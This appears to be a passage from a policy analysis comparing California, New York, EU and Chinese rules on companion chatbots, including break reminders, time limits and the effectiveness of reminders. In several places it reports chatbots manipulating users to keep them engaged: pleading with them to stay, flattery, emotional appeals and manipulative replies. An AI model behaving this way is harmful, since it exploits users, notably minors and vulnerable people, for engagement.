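| China's measures on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Content, disclosure, break reminders, easy exit | Everyone |

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). If companies know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes an early draft that also required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but the final law omits both requirements.

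SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, takes a stricter approach. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), push notifications to children will be off by default from 1 July 2027. Conversations will be limited to one hour each and two hours a day in total, and only a parent will be able to change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. They can't use dark patterns in the controls. A company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply these protections to everyone, so some adults may benefit too.

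An earlier version of the bill would have barred notifications only during specified hours, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Legislators replaced this timing rule with one that keeps notifications off by default. In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit by several states over harm to teenagers. Under the settlement, it will stop sending underage users notifications during school hours, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). This prevents interruptions during lessons but not in the evening.

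Both California laws define a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. They exclude bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant that remembers its user and chats about their life could therefore be covered, though a work tool probably isn't. Adam's Law is named after a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, so its supporters evidently had general chatbots in mind.

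New York's 2025 law requires a notice, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that the user isn't communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). It doesn't require a suggestion to take a break. Under the definition published by the New York State Senate, the law covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, sustain a personal dialogue and ask unprompted questions about emotions.

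The 2026 law bans those questions for users under 18. The New York State Senate's text also bans flattery and the use of personal or health information from any earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, says the law also bans emotional appeals and covers AI companions that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", which could include general assistants.

These are similar to the limits on content and mood described above, and they have the same drawback. If a 16-year-old mentions a hospital appointment on Monday, the assistant can't ask on Wednesday how it went, because that would be an unprompted question about feelings and would use information from an earlier session.

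*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a company that violates New York's law could have to pay damages, destroy data or shut down its chatbot. California can fine a company up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. At 2.5 cents per message, as in the earlier example, a company would have to send 200,000 messages to earn $5,000.

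Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general assistants and protects adults. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A message that keeps someone in an app for 80 seconds probably doesn't meet that standard. A series of messages that leads someone to sign a lease they can't afford might, but only if the technique counts as manipulative, which is less clear because the messages in the example were true.

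Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it doesn't name loneliness. A separate ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, and the European Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover an assistant that infers sadness from text messages at home.

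The Digital Fairness Act could fill some of this gap. In 2025, the Commission consulted the public on topics including addictive design and personalization that exploits people's vulnerabilities.

China's 2025 draft rules cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, so an assistant that only books flights would fall outside them. They would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. They would also forbid companion services from obstructing a user who wants to leave, which would apply to pleading with users to stay after they say goodbye.

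### Do break reminders work?

A reminder every three hours would have had no effect in the studies of companion chatbots described earlier. Participants in Kirk's trial talked for five to ten minutes a day, and their wish for AI companionship still grew. De Freitas's participants had chatted for 15 minutes or less when the manipulative replies kept them longer. Someone who answers 30 notifications a day and spends two minutes on each also spends an hour a day without having a long conversation.

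Reminders on social media have also had little effect. According to internal TikTok documents reported by NPR in 2024, teenagers averaged about 108.5 minutes a day on the app before it introduced a prompt that appeared after an hour of daily use, and about 107 minutes afterward. Videos differ from conversations, but there is little reason to expect a companion's users to leave more readily, especially if the companion can respond to the reminder by pleading with them to stay.

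Adam's Law replaces the required reminder every three hours with time limits, which don't depend on a child's willingness to stop. But it sets no separate date for ending the reminder requirement, so under California's usual rule that requirement ends on 1 January 2027. The time limits start six months later, so in between, California apparently won't require companies to give children either reminders or time limits.
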